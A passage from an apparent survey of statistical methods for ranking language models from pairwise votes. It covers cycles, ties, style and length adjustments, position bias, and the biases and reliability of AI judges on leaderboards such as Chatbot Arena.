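The ranking part puts A 35 Elo points above B and 70 above C, the same as the Bradley–Terry fit with equal votes. The two agree closely when win rates are near 50%. The cyclic part accounts for about a third of the total squared log-odds. The majorities still don't form a cycle, because the ranking part outweighs the cyclic part between A and C. In the 60% cycle, the ranking part is zero.

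With more models, and votes on every pair, a model's score in the ranking part is its average log-odds of being preferred over each model, counting itself as zero. The cyclic part for each pair is the log-odds between the two models minus the difference in their scores.

Sampling error always creates some cyclic part, so an analyst has to compare it with what noise would produce. Xing found a larger cyclic part than noise would explain in human votes from Chatbot Arena. This is evidence that the log-odds aren't additive, but it doesn't show that any three models beat one another in a circle. Bakshi and colleagues' result suggests that most of the misfit doesn't change the models' order.

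### How often AI rankings contain cycles

AI judges' preferences can form cycles on individual questions. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, which ranks models by their win rate against a single baseline. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three models, two at a time, showing each pair in both orders to offset the judge's bias towards one position. Its preferences were inconsistent on about 4% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close.

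Those percentages include near-ties, because Xu and colleagues counted an instruction as inconsistent even if the judge preferred A to B and B to C but was undecided between A and C. Without ties, the range falls to between 0.25% and 2.9%. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding raised the number of inconsistent instructions for the three closely matched models from 68 to 153.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, with 67.96% of responses in cyclic groups when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. Its measure treats a verdict that flips with the order of the answers as a tie, and a tie as a link in both directions. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and A ties with D, all four answers count as part of a cyclic group. One flipped verdict can therefore place a long list of otherwise consistently ranked answers in a cyclic group. The figure is better read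 as a sign of how often the judge was undecided.

The cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. Among 20 models, they found no three whose overall win rates formed a cycle. One cycle appeared when they showed each pair in a single random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The choice of baseline affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, any two of the 20 resulting rankings gave 61% of the models the same rank. Some of this instability is probably chance, since closely matched models will swap places on any finite set of questions. We would expect the rest when strong transitivity fails.

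They then compared every model with every other (a round-robin) and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. Spearman's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Kendall's correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means that the round-robin ordered 13 of the 190 pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, down from 17. This improvement is small compared with that from adjusting for answer length, which alone had raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%.

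*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,472 games of Werewolf, a party game of hidden identities, played by eight models on Google's platform for pitting models against each other. It counted a win for one model over another whenever the first scored higher in a game. The majority results between pairs of models contained no cycle, which is evidence that these models can be ranked in a consistent order.

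They also drew random samples from these games to see how much the result depended on the amount of data. Samples of the full size contained 0.047 cycles on average, while samples of 1,000 games contained 2.048. Someone with only 1,000 games would probably have wrongly reported cycles.

Werewolf may not be representative, even of Game Arena. In Game Arena's poker tournament, GPT-5 mini lost by far the most chips of the ten models, and seven opponents beat it comfortably. Yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. If Flash beat any of those seven opponents overall, the results contain a cycle, because that opponent beat GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 mini beat Flash. Flash finished the tournament in profit, so a cycle seems likely, unless the 55% was luck.

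### Remedies and what they cost

A round-robin doesn't remove a cycle, but with equal numbers of votes, the order no longer depends on the schedule. However, it requires many comparisons. Adding one model to a list of 427 would require 427 new pairings, where a fixed baseline requires one. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament called SWIM that would need only nine. It works like a binary search: the new model meets a random opponent first, and then whichever remaining model has the closest rating. In their tests, SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round-robin did. But because it chooses opponents by strength, the schedule can influence the ratings again.

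Another approach adds a cyclic term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = u_i − u_j + c_ij

Okahara and colleagues fit such a model with a prior that shrinks the cyclic terms c_ij towards zero unless the votes clearly support them. The model estimates the probability that a consistent order exists, and it ranks competitors in blocks where the data can't separate them individually. They applied it to two datasets on dominance among animals. A chat arena would be harder because the number of independent cyclic terms grows from 171 with 20 models to 90,525 with 427. Spread evenly, Arena's nine million text votes would give only about 100 per pair, which leaves a standard error of five percentage points on each win rate.

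Multi-dimensional ratings need fewer numbers. They give each model a position (x, y) as well as a rating:

log-odds that i beats j = u_i − u_j + (x_i y_j − y_i x_j)

Three models with equal ratings, spaced evenly around a circle, each have the same advantage over the next, which makes a cycle. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a version with more dimensions to predict which of two answers people prefer. They prove that with positions alone, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles leave no room for a model that beats every member. Adding ratings solves this. Their combined model, built on a small language model, improved on Bradley–Terry by 1.23% on a standard test of preference prediction. The analyst still has to choose the number of dimensions, and readers have to interpret positions that have no obvious meaning. Tang and colleagues found that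 richer systems predicted Arena votes no better than Elo, which suggests that the extra numbers may not be worth the effort there.

Voting rules don't model log-odds. Copeland's rule gives a model one point for each opponent it beats and half a point for each tie. Ranked Pairs accepts the majorities one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Both rules put A first in the earlier example, where A narrowly beats B but Bradley–Terry ranks B higher. But Copeland's rule ignores the size of a majority, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win. In Werewolf, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 were two Elo points apart but received Copeland scores of six and five. If a cycle is perfectly even, both rules must either declare a tie or break it arbitrarily.

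Equilibrium-based evaluation replaces the ranking with a mixture of models that no opponent can beat. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method as a game in which two players each pick a model and voters compare the two. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities with which a player can pick models and win at least half the time on average, whatever the other player does. In the 60% cycle, each model has a probability of 1/3. If instead A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%, the probabilities are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C.

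Maximal lotteries have two properties that Bradley–Terry lacks. A model that beats every other model gets all the probability, and releasing copies of a model only divides its share among them. On LMArena votes, the lottery that Khalaf and colleagues computed gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it does not show which model came second.

The probabilities can also jump when the mix of users shifts slightly. In Khalaf and colleagues' example, English speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer 3 to 1, which makes a cycle. Model 1 gets all the probability if English speakers cast 51% of the votes, but models 1 and 3 get almost half each if English speakers cast 49%. Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the win rate in the worst-served group, but this requires deciding which groups to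 protect.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, use a method called NashEval to compute a separate equilibrium for each prompt. They tested it on ten language models and 8,742 prompts, sampling preferences from three judges who were each consistent. Their main measure was exploitability, the margin by which the best possible opponent would win, so lower is better. NashEval scored 0.380, two prompt-specific versions of Bradley–Terry scored 0.395 and 0.401, and a single maximal lottery for all prompts scored 0.423. Tailoring the evaluation to the prompt seems to have mattered more here than allowing for cycles, since both Bradley–Terry versions did better than the lottery. In simulations with one voter, where no cycle could arise, NashEval did about as well as Bradley–Terry.

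## Ties, position and style in human votes

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for ties, but voters often choose them. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena comparisons in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 20.4% were ties. Anyone who turns such votes into ratings has to decide how to count ties.

Suppose model A wins 30% of its comparisons with B, loses 10% and ties the other 60%. The usual rule counts a tie as half a win for each side, which gives A a score of 60% and a lead of 70 Elo points. If the analyst drops the ties instead, A has three wins for every loss and leads by 191 points. Chatbot Arena adopted the half-win rule, entering each tie as one win and one loss, both at half the weight of a decisive vote, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

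The 70-point lead predicts A's average score over all votes, and the 191-point lead predicts its win rate among votes that pick a winner. When two models are close, the half-win rule shrinks the lead by roughly the share of ties, so with 20% ties a 10-point lead becomes about 8 points. If every pair of models had the same tie rate and the same number of votes, the half-win rule would not change the ranking.

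When tie rates differ between pairs, two models can swap places depending on whether ties count as half-wins or are dropped. Take three models with 100 votes on each pair. A and B tie every time, A beats C 70 to 30 with no ties, and B beats C 18 to 2 with 80 ties. Counting ties as half-wins puts A about 29 points ahead of B, while dropping them puts B 235 points ahead of A. Which model should rank first depends on what the reader wants to know. Voters can seldom tell B from C but nearly always prefer B when they can, whereas A's answers are often better than C's and sometimes worse.

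Arena now mixes the two rules to some extent. Its votes from direct chats contain no ties, because it discards sessions in which the user skips the vote. If people who would have clicked "tie" skip instead, the model with 30% wins and 10% losses would win 75% of its direct-chat votes but score 60% in ordinary ones, and no single rating gap can match both figures.

### Two models with a third outcome

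Two classic extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, assumes that a voter declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. If γ is a model's strength and ν is a tie parameter of at least 1, then

P(A wins) = γ_A / (γ_A + νγ_B)
P(B wins) = γ_B / (νγ_A + γ_B)

and the remaining probability belongs to the tie. Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

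P(A wins) = γ_A / [γ_A + γ_B + ν√(γ_A γ_B)]
P(tie) = ν√(γ_A γ_B) / [γ_A + γ_B + ν√(γ_A γ_B)]

Here ν can be any number from zero upwards. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap in strength widens. Both can reproduce the 30–10–60 split exactly, but they disagree about the lead:

| Treatment of ties | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each side | 70 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 117 points |
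| Davidson | 191 points |
| Ties dropped | 191 points |

The last two rows agree because Davidson's model works in two stages, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out. The first stage determines whether the voter picks a winner. If the voter does, the second stage follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so the number of ties does not affect the gap between a single pair of models.

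In *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, a paper about chess, Edwards (2025) criticizes how Davidson's model treats draws. Under the model, a player with 48 wins and 24 losses is twice as strong as the opponent. A player with 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws has the same score, 48 points to 24, but comes out four times as strong. Edwards argues that many draws are a sign of similar strength, and proposes estimating the strengths first, in a way consistent with counting a draw as half a win, and then estimating the frequency of draws.

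The objection matters less when there are many models and every pair gets the same number of votes. Davidson's ratings then rank the models by total score, counting a tie as half a win, so the order matches the half-win rule and only the gaps between ratings differ. In the three-model example, Davidson's model also puts A first.

Counting a tie as half a win implicitly assumes a model of ties. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that Elo with half-wins is equivalent to Davidson's model with ν fixed at 2, apart from a change of scale. At that value, equally strong players tie half the time, far more often than voters chose ties in the data of Ameli and colleagues.

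A single ν for all pairs didn't predict those ties well either, so Ameli and colleagues let ν differ between pairs, using a limited number of extra parameters per model. They fitted each version to 90% of the votes and tested it on the rest. For the Rao–Kupper model, ten extra parameters per model cut the typical error in a pair's predicted number of ties from 67.4 to 32.1. With 20, it began to fit noise, so the error rose to 66.4 even as the fit to the original 90% continued to improve.

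The way ties were modelled had little effect on the order of Chatbot Arena's leaderboard. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 statistical models, including Bradley–Terry with ties counted as half-wins and with ties left out. The Kendall correlation between any two of the resulting rankings was at least 0.96, so they ordered at most about 2% of pairs of AI models differently. Modelling ties is still useful for predicting how often two AI models will tie.

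### Equal models or an easy prompt

The half-win rule treats a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, so it pulls their ratings together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that a tie is more often evidence of an easy question. For example, two models will both name the capital of France correctly, even if one is much better at contract law.

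They tested four rating systems on about 160,000 arena votes covering text, search and images. Each system predicted every vote, including the ties, before updating its ratings. When the systems ignored ties in their updates, their accuracy rose by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms. On the search votes, for example, the accuracy of a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each vote rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference.

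Tang, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the prompts from 3,000 votes for difficulty and objectivity. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' ratings was barely related to how often they tied.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson's model predicts something similar. If evenly matched AI models tie in 35% of votes, Davidson's predicts ties in 34% of votes for a gap of 100 Elo points and about 32% for a gap of 200. The gains in accuracy are also small, and they come from systems that process votes one at a time, so they are not a strong reason to drop ties when fitting all the votes at once.

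If a site's visitors start asking easier questions, more votes will be ties, and the half-win rule will push the ratings closer together even if no model has changed.

A tie can also mean that both answers failed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat leaderboard whose voters can choose "both good" or "both bad". The rating formula has only one value for a tie, so it treats these two votes the same.

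### Adding length to the formula

Votes that do pick a winner may depend on features that a ranking should arguably ignore, such as how long each answer is. A covariate for such a feature enters the Bradley–Terry model as an extra term:

log-odds that A wins = (u_A − u_B) + β(x_A − x_B)

Here x_A and x_B measure the feature in the two answers, and β is a coefficient that applies to every pair. The feature adds one column of data to the regression.

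Suppose A usually writes longer answers than B. In votes where A's answer is one unit longer, A wins 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.405. In votes where the answers are equally long, A wins 53.9% of the time, a log-odds of 0.156. The difference, 0.249, is β. A's adjusted lead is its lead at equal length, which is 27 Elo points. If A's answers were nearly always one unit longer, its unadjusted lead would be close to 70 points.

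The real regression estimates β from all pairs of models and assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect on the log-odds for each pair. If A always wrote far more than B, there would be no votes between responses of equal length from the two, so their adjusted gap would be extrapolated from how votes involving other models vary with length.

The coefficient in this example is the one Chatbot Arena found for length when it introduced "style control" in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measures length in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, and also counts headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum, so a difference of 20 tokens counts as 2% between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 33% between answers of 20 and 40. It then rescales the features to make their coefficients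 comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is customary, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of votes.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, ahead of lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold (0.019). When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists picked up some of the effect of length. For the same reason, the individual coefficients should not be read as the separate effects of each feature.

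### How the rankings moved

Style control rearranged the leaderboard of August 2024 considerably, although the leader stayed the same:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

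Three models that shared sixth place ended up as many as 14 places apart. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini are small, cheap models whose high original ranks had puzzled their users.

Rankings on other leaderboards have shifted similarly. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of votes, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These figures are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

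In at least one arena, bold text and varied vocabulary are more strongly associated with winning than length is. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a chat arena run by the French government. They measured 13 features, including several that Arena's first version lacked. With all 13 in the regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving 50-word window. They define their features differently from LMSYS, so the coefficients aren't directly comparable. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks.

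The 2024 version also omitted tone. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji counts and tone, which an AI model sorted into five grades. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

An adjusted rating still includes the effects of any style features the analyst hasn't measured, such as a confident tone that makes errors harder to notice. Developers who know which features the leaderboard corrects for have more to gain from working on the unmeasured ones.

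The effects of style also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so it made the unadjusted Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. This was a sensible precaution, since a coefficient estimated on chat could have corrected the search rankings by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction.

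### What an adjustment should remove

A leads B by 70 points when its answers are one unit longer and by 27 points at equal length. The 27-point lead is the fair one if A's extra text is padding and voters are impressed by its length. But if the extra text consists of useful steps and examples that B left out, voters prefer A because its answers help them more, and adjusting for length takes away 43 points that A earned.

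A model that shows its reasoning on a hard question will write a longer answer, and the answer will probably also be better. The votes would be the same whether voters favored the length or the quality, so votes and lengths alone can't distinguish the two explanations. LMSYS acknowledges this problem in its original description of style control.

Loading time is an even clearer case. Scale AI controls for it and found that voters favoured answers that took longer to load, though few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a delay with careful thought, but adds that the effect could come from something it didn't measure. For example, slower models often reason more before they answer, which can improve the answer. If that explains the effect, controlling for loading time penalises models for the benefits of reasoning. With loading time as the only control, the version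 of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh.

How well the regression fits the votes is little help in choosing between adjustments. In the French data, adding length and language to the formatting features moved the ratings further from the unadjusted ones, but raised the share of votes the regression classified correctly to only 64.2%, from 63.7% or less. Each model has a fairly stable style, so the regression can shift credit between a model's rating and its style with little effect on the predictions.

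An outside measure of quality might settle the matter. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured capability better. In *RSI Arena* (2026), style control narrowed the spread in ratings across ten models from 365 to 208 points. Models with longer answers still tended to have higher ratings, though the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.72. The better models may write more, or the adjustment may have left part of the bias in place, but it is hard to tell which from ten models and 795 votes.

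Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems right, because different people need them. Someone choosing a chat assistant will get its answers at whatever length it writes them, so the raw ranking is closer to what they need. A company that will limit every answer to 100 words has more use for the adjusted ranking. Models that swap places between the two deserve a closer look, especially if they differ mainly in style.

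Some style features are part of what the user asked for. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and they suspect this is because of requests such as "Roast me". A cheerful reply to that prompt fails the task, and correcting for tone would remove part of the penalty for failing.

### Position and earlier turns

Position on the screen is a much simpler problem, because no one wants a model to gain points for appearing on the left. The correction is a single constant, δ:

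log-odds that the left-hand model wins = u_left − u_right + δ

Such terms go back to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*.

Position bias does little harm, even without a correction, if answers are randomly assigned to the left or right. Suppose appearing on the left adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, enough to win 55% of votes between equal models. A model with a true lead of 100 Elo points then wins 68.5% of its comparisons on the left and 59.3% on the right. The average is 63.9%, compared with 64.0% without the bias. If the same model always appeared on the left, its rating would be 35 points too high.

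In the French data, the first-listed model won 49.94% of decisive votes, which is indistinguishable from half. Zilinskas and colleagues note that this is consistent with the balanced way in which the dataset was built, so it may not reveal much about the voters. (AI judges often do have a strong position bias.)

In May 2026, Arena did report a position bias in its direct-chat votes, which interrupt a conversation with a single model. Voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias, named is_direct_battle and same_org_indicator. The corrected formula presumably looks something like this:

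log-odds that the left-hand model wins = u_left − u_right + δD + θ(S_left − S_right)

D is 1 for a direct-chat vote and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if a model comes from the same organisation as the earlier turns and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates δ and θ together with the ratings.

The first term is uncontroversial. The second needs more thought, because voters might favour a familiar organisation for at least two reasons. The new answer may seem a better continuation because it resembles the earlier ones in tone and layout. Or the people who choose to chat with a company's models may really like how those models write, in which case the votes express the true preference of an unusual group.

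For a general leaderboard, it is reasonable to remove the advantage in both cases. Otherwise a company would gain points only because many visitors were already using its models. If the advantage were worth 35 points and half of the sessions began with one company's models, that company would gain about 17 points in these votes over a company whose models started no sessions.

However, a single θ is accurate only if the advantage is the same for every organisation. If one organisation's users are more loyal than those of the others, the correction will remove too little of that organisation's advantage and too much of the others'. Arena could check this by estimating θ separately for each large organisation, or by comparing ratings from direct chats with ratings from ordinary votes.

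The problem is harder for Scale AI, which always compares an answer from the model the user is already chatting with to one from a challenger. Scale AI adds a term for the current model, but users chose that model themselves, so the coefficient mixes the benefit of continuing a conversation with people's tendency to pick models they like. Arena draws both models at random, so a model comes from the same organisation as the earlier turns only by chance.

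Style can't be randomised in the same way, because an answer's length comes from the model that wrote it, and the abilities that a ranking is supposed to measure partly determine how much the model has to say. An experimenter could imitate random assignment by preparing two versions of an answer with the same facts, one of them padded, and showing each voter one version at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Such a trial could measure how much padding alone sways voters. It would be less useful for studying answers that are long because the question needed a long answer, since shortening them would also remove some of their content.

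## AI judges and judges of unequal reliability

Besides being cheap, an AI judge can grade a whole set of answers again whenever a developer changes a model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two AI models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that disagreement between annotators makes human grading hard to reproduce. (AI judges have their own version of this problem, because a company can update or withdraw a model without notice.)

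AI judges often disagree with people on single comparisons but still produce a similar ranking. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compared eight AI judges with human votes from LMArena. When the person and the judge both picked a winner, they picked the same one 72% to 78% of the time. The judges' rankings of 55 models had Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking, because random disagreements mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

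Systematic disagreements between judges don't cancel out. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, Kargi and Salinas found that changing the judge moved Gemini-2.5's win rate from 79.0% to 49.1% and its rank from second to eighth. The published margins of error were about two percentage points.

### Position

The usual test for position bias is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) ran this test on pairs of similar answers from one model and found that most AI judges favoured whichever came first.

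Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) still found a large bias toward the first answer in *Who Judges Matters*, which tested four families of open models, mostly from 2024, as judges on 9,312 comparisons. The judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner on 55.4% of pairs overall, with rates of 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

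Indecision can also cause reversals. If a judge independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. Gemma's 78.8% reversal rate would correspond to a q of about 0.88. The rates for Llama and Qwen could reflect indecision, a milder position bias or both.

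More recent judges do better. Three that Kargi and Salinas tested picked the first answer 61% to 66% of the time and reversed their verdicts on 30% to 36% of pairs. But GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second answer in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

The standard remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results, so that a reversed pair counts as a tie. Neither model then gains from its position, but the gap between them shrinks. For example, a judge without position bias might pick A over B 70% of the time, a lead of 147 Elo points. If position bias adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, the judge picks the first of two equal answers 88% of the time. A then wins 94.5% of comparisons when it comes first and 24.0% when it comes second. The average is 59.3%, a lead of only 65 points. A is still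 ahead, but confirming its lead takes more comparisons.

Swapping does nothing about a preference for long answers or for a related model's prose, because the text is the same in both orders.

### Length

To separate the effect of length from that of quality, Xu, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had extra elaboration. It preferred the elaborated answer every time. It also preferred formatted text to plain text every time, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler, so the bias seems to be towards answers that look substantial.

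Kargi and Salinas used a less controlled approach, looking at comparisons where a judge scored the two answers almost equally. The Qwen judges preferred the longer answer least often, in 55% of these cases, and a small Gemma model preferred it most often, in 81%.

Adding length to the Bradley–Terry model, as in the previous section, is the obvious correction. On a leaderboard of models, the regression can compare each model's long answers with its short ones. It can't do this when the aim is to rank individual answers, say to find the best five of 30 drafts, because each draft has only one length. Write θ_i for the quality of answer i, x_i for its length and c for the length coefficient. Then for any number δ, the changes

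new θ_i = θ_i + δx_i
new c = c − δ

leave every predicted win rate the same. The judge's verdicts can't distinguish a good long answer from a mediocre one that benefits from its length, however many verdicts there are. Software will still report a coefficient, because regularisation picks one, in effect by assuming that length and quality are unrelated.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark in which that assumption was true. They assembled answers from true and false statements and added filler to some, regardless of accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the uncorrected ranking found half of the five best answers, and the corrected one found 82%. Four other cheap judges gained 20 to 32 percentage points, while the strongest of the 15 judges gained nothing because they had little length bias to correct. On datasets where longer answers tended to be better, the correction made the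 ranking worse.

To avoid the assumption, researchers can either write a short and a long version of each answer, so that the regression can estimate c, or use a few answers of known quality (ten or more in the reported tests) to check whether the correction helps.

Better judges reduce these biases but do not necessarily remove them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, along with successive MiniMax models, and found that the stronger ones still had some position and length bias.

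### Judges that prefer their relatives

When an AI judge prefers its own answer, the judge may be biased or the answer may be better. The 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* had too little data to determine which.

Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to remove differences in answer quality when measuring whether models favour their own answers. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models, and kept pairs whose scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They then measured how often each model picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer in similar pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, an excess of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of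 42.2%, a deficit of 22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

These figures probably mix self-preference with taste. A model that likes short answers and writes short answers will pick its own more often even if it can't tell who wrote them. The baseline doesn't remove this effect, because it averages over both answers in each pair. The result also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equally good.

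Awuni and colleagues studied a related bias, favouring models from the same family, and no judge in their experiment graded its own answers. They asked whether a family's answers do better with a judge from that family than with the other three judges:

| Family of the answers | Win rate with a judge from that family | Average win rate with the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
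| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four families gained between 3 and 8 points. The more obvious method of comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. It gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. Each word fragment was about twice as predictable to judges in their own family's answers as in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since a shared style could make a judge both better at predicting the text and more likely to prefer it.

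Judges' scores also depend on who they believe wrote an answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges score selections instead of written text, which removes differences in style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. Selections scored higher when labelled as the judge's own and lower when labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Removing author labels is therefore worthwhile, though it can't hide a familiar style.

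### Why more AI votes stop helping

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but a judge's fixed biases make A win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%.

| Votes | Likely range of A's win rate | Chance that A ranks first | Chance that a 95% interval includes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43–63% | 69% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 50–56% | 97% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 52–54% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With 100 votes, the analyst would probably admit to being unsure. With 10,000, A leads by about 21 Elo points with a margin of error of seven, and the analyst would confidently report a difference that doesn't exist. The expected squared error of the win rate is

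bias² + p(1 − p)/n

where p is 0.53 and n is the number of votes. More votes reduce only the second term, which falls below the first after about 280 votes.

Adding different judges helps if their errors differ. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, Kish's formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's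 majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to do this less than once.

These figures concern verdicts on single items, whereas a ranking of models averages over many items. If the judges all misread a sentence in one prompt, the error may hurt model A there, while a different error hurts model B on the next prompt, so such errors can cancel out. A shared preference for one model's style is more harmful because it consistently favors that model. A panel does seem to improve ratings only modestly. When Kargi and Salinas combined eight judges, the average error relative to human ratings fell from 18.5 Elo points to 15.9.

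### Giving each judge a reliability

Some judges are more discerning than others, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit treats their votes alike. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, presented a model in January 2026 that gives each judge k a reliability γ_k:

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γ_k(u_i − u_j)

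A large γ_k means that judge k consistently picks the higher-rated model, while a γ_k near zero means that it picks almost at random. Doubling every rating and halving every γ_k would not change the predicted preferences, so the reliabilities are constrained to multiply to one, which fixes the scale. The program estimates ratings and reliabilities together, without human votes.

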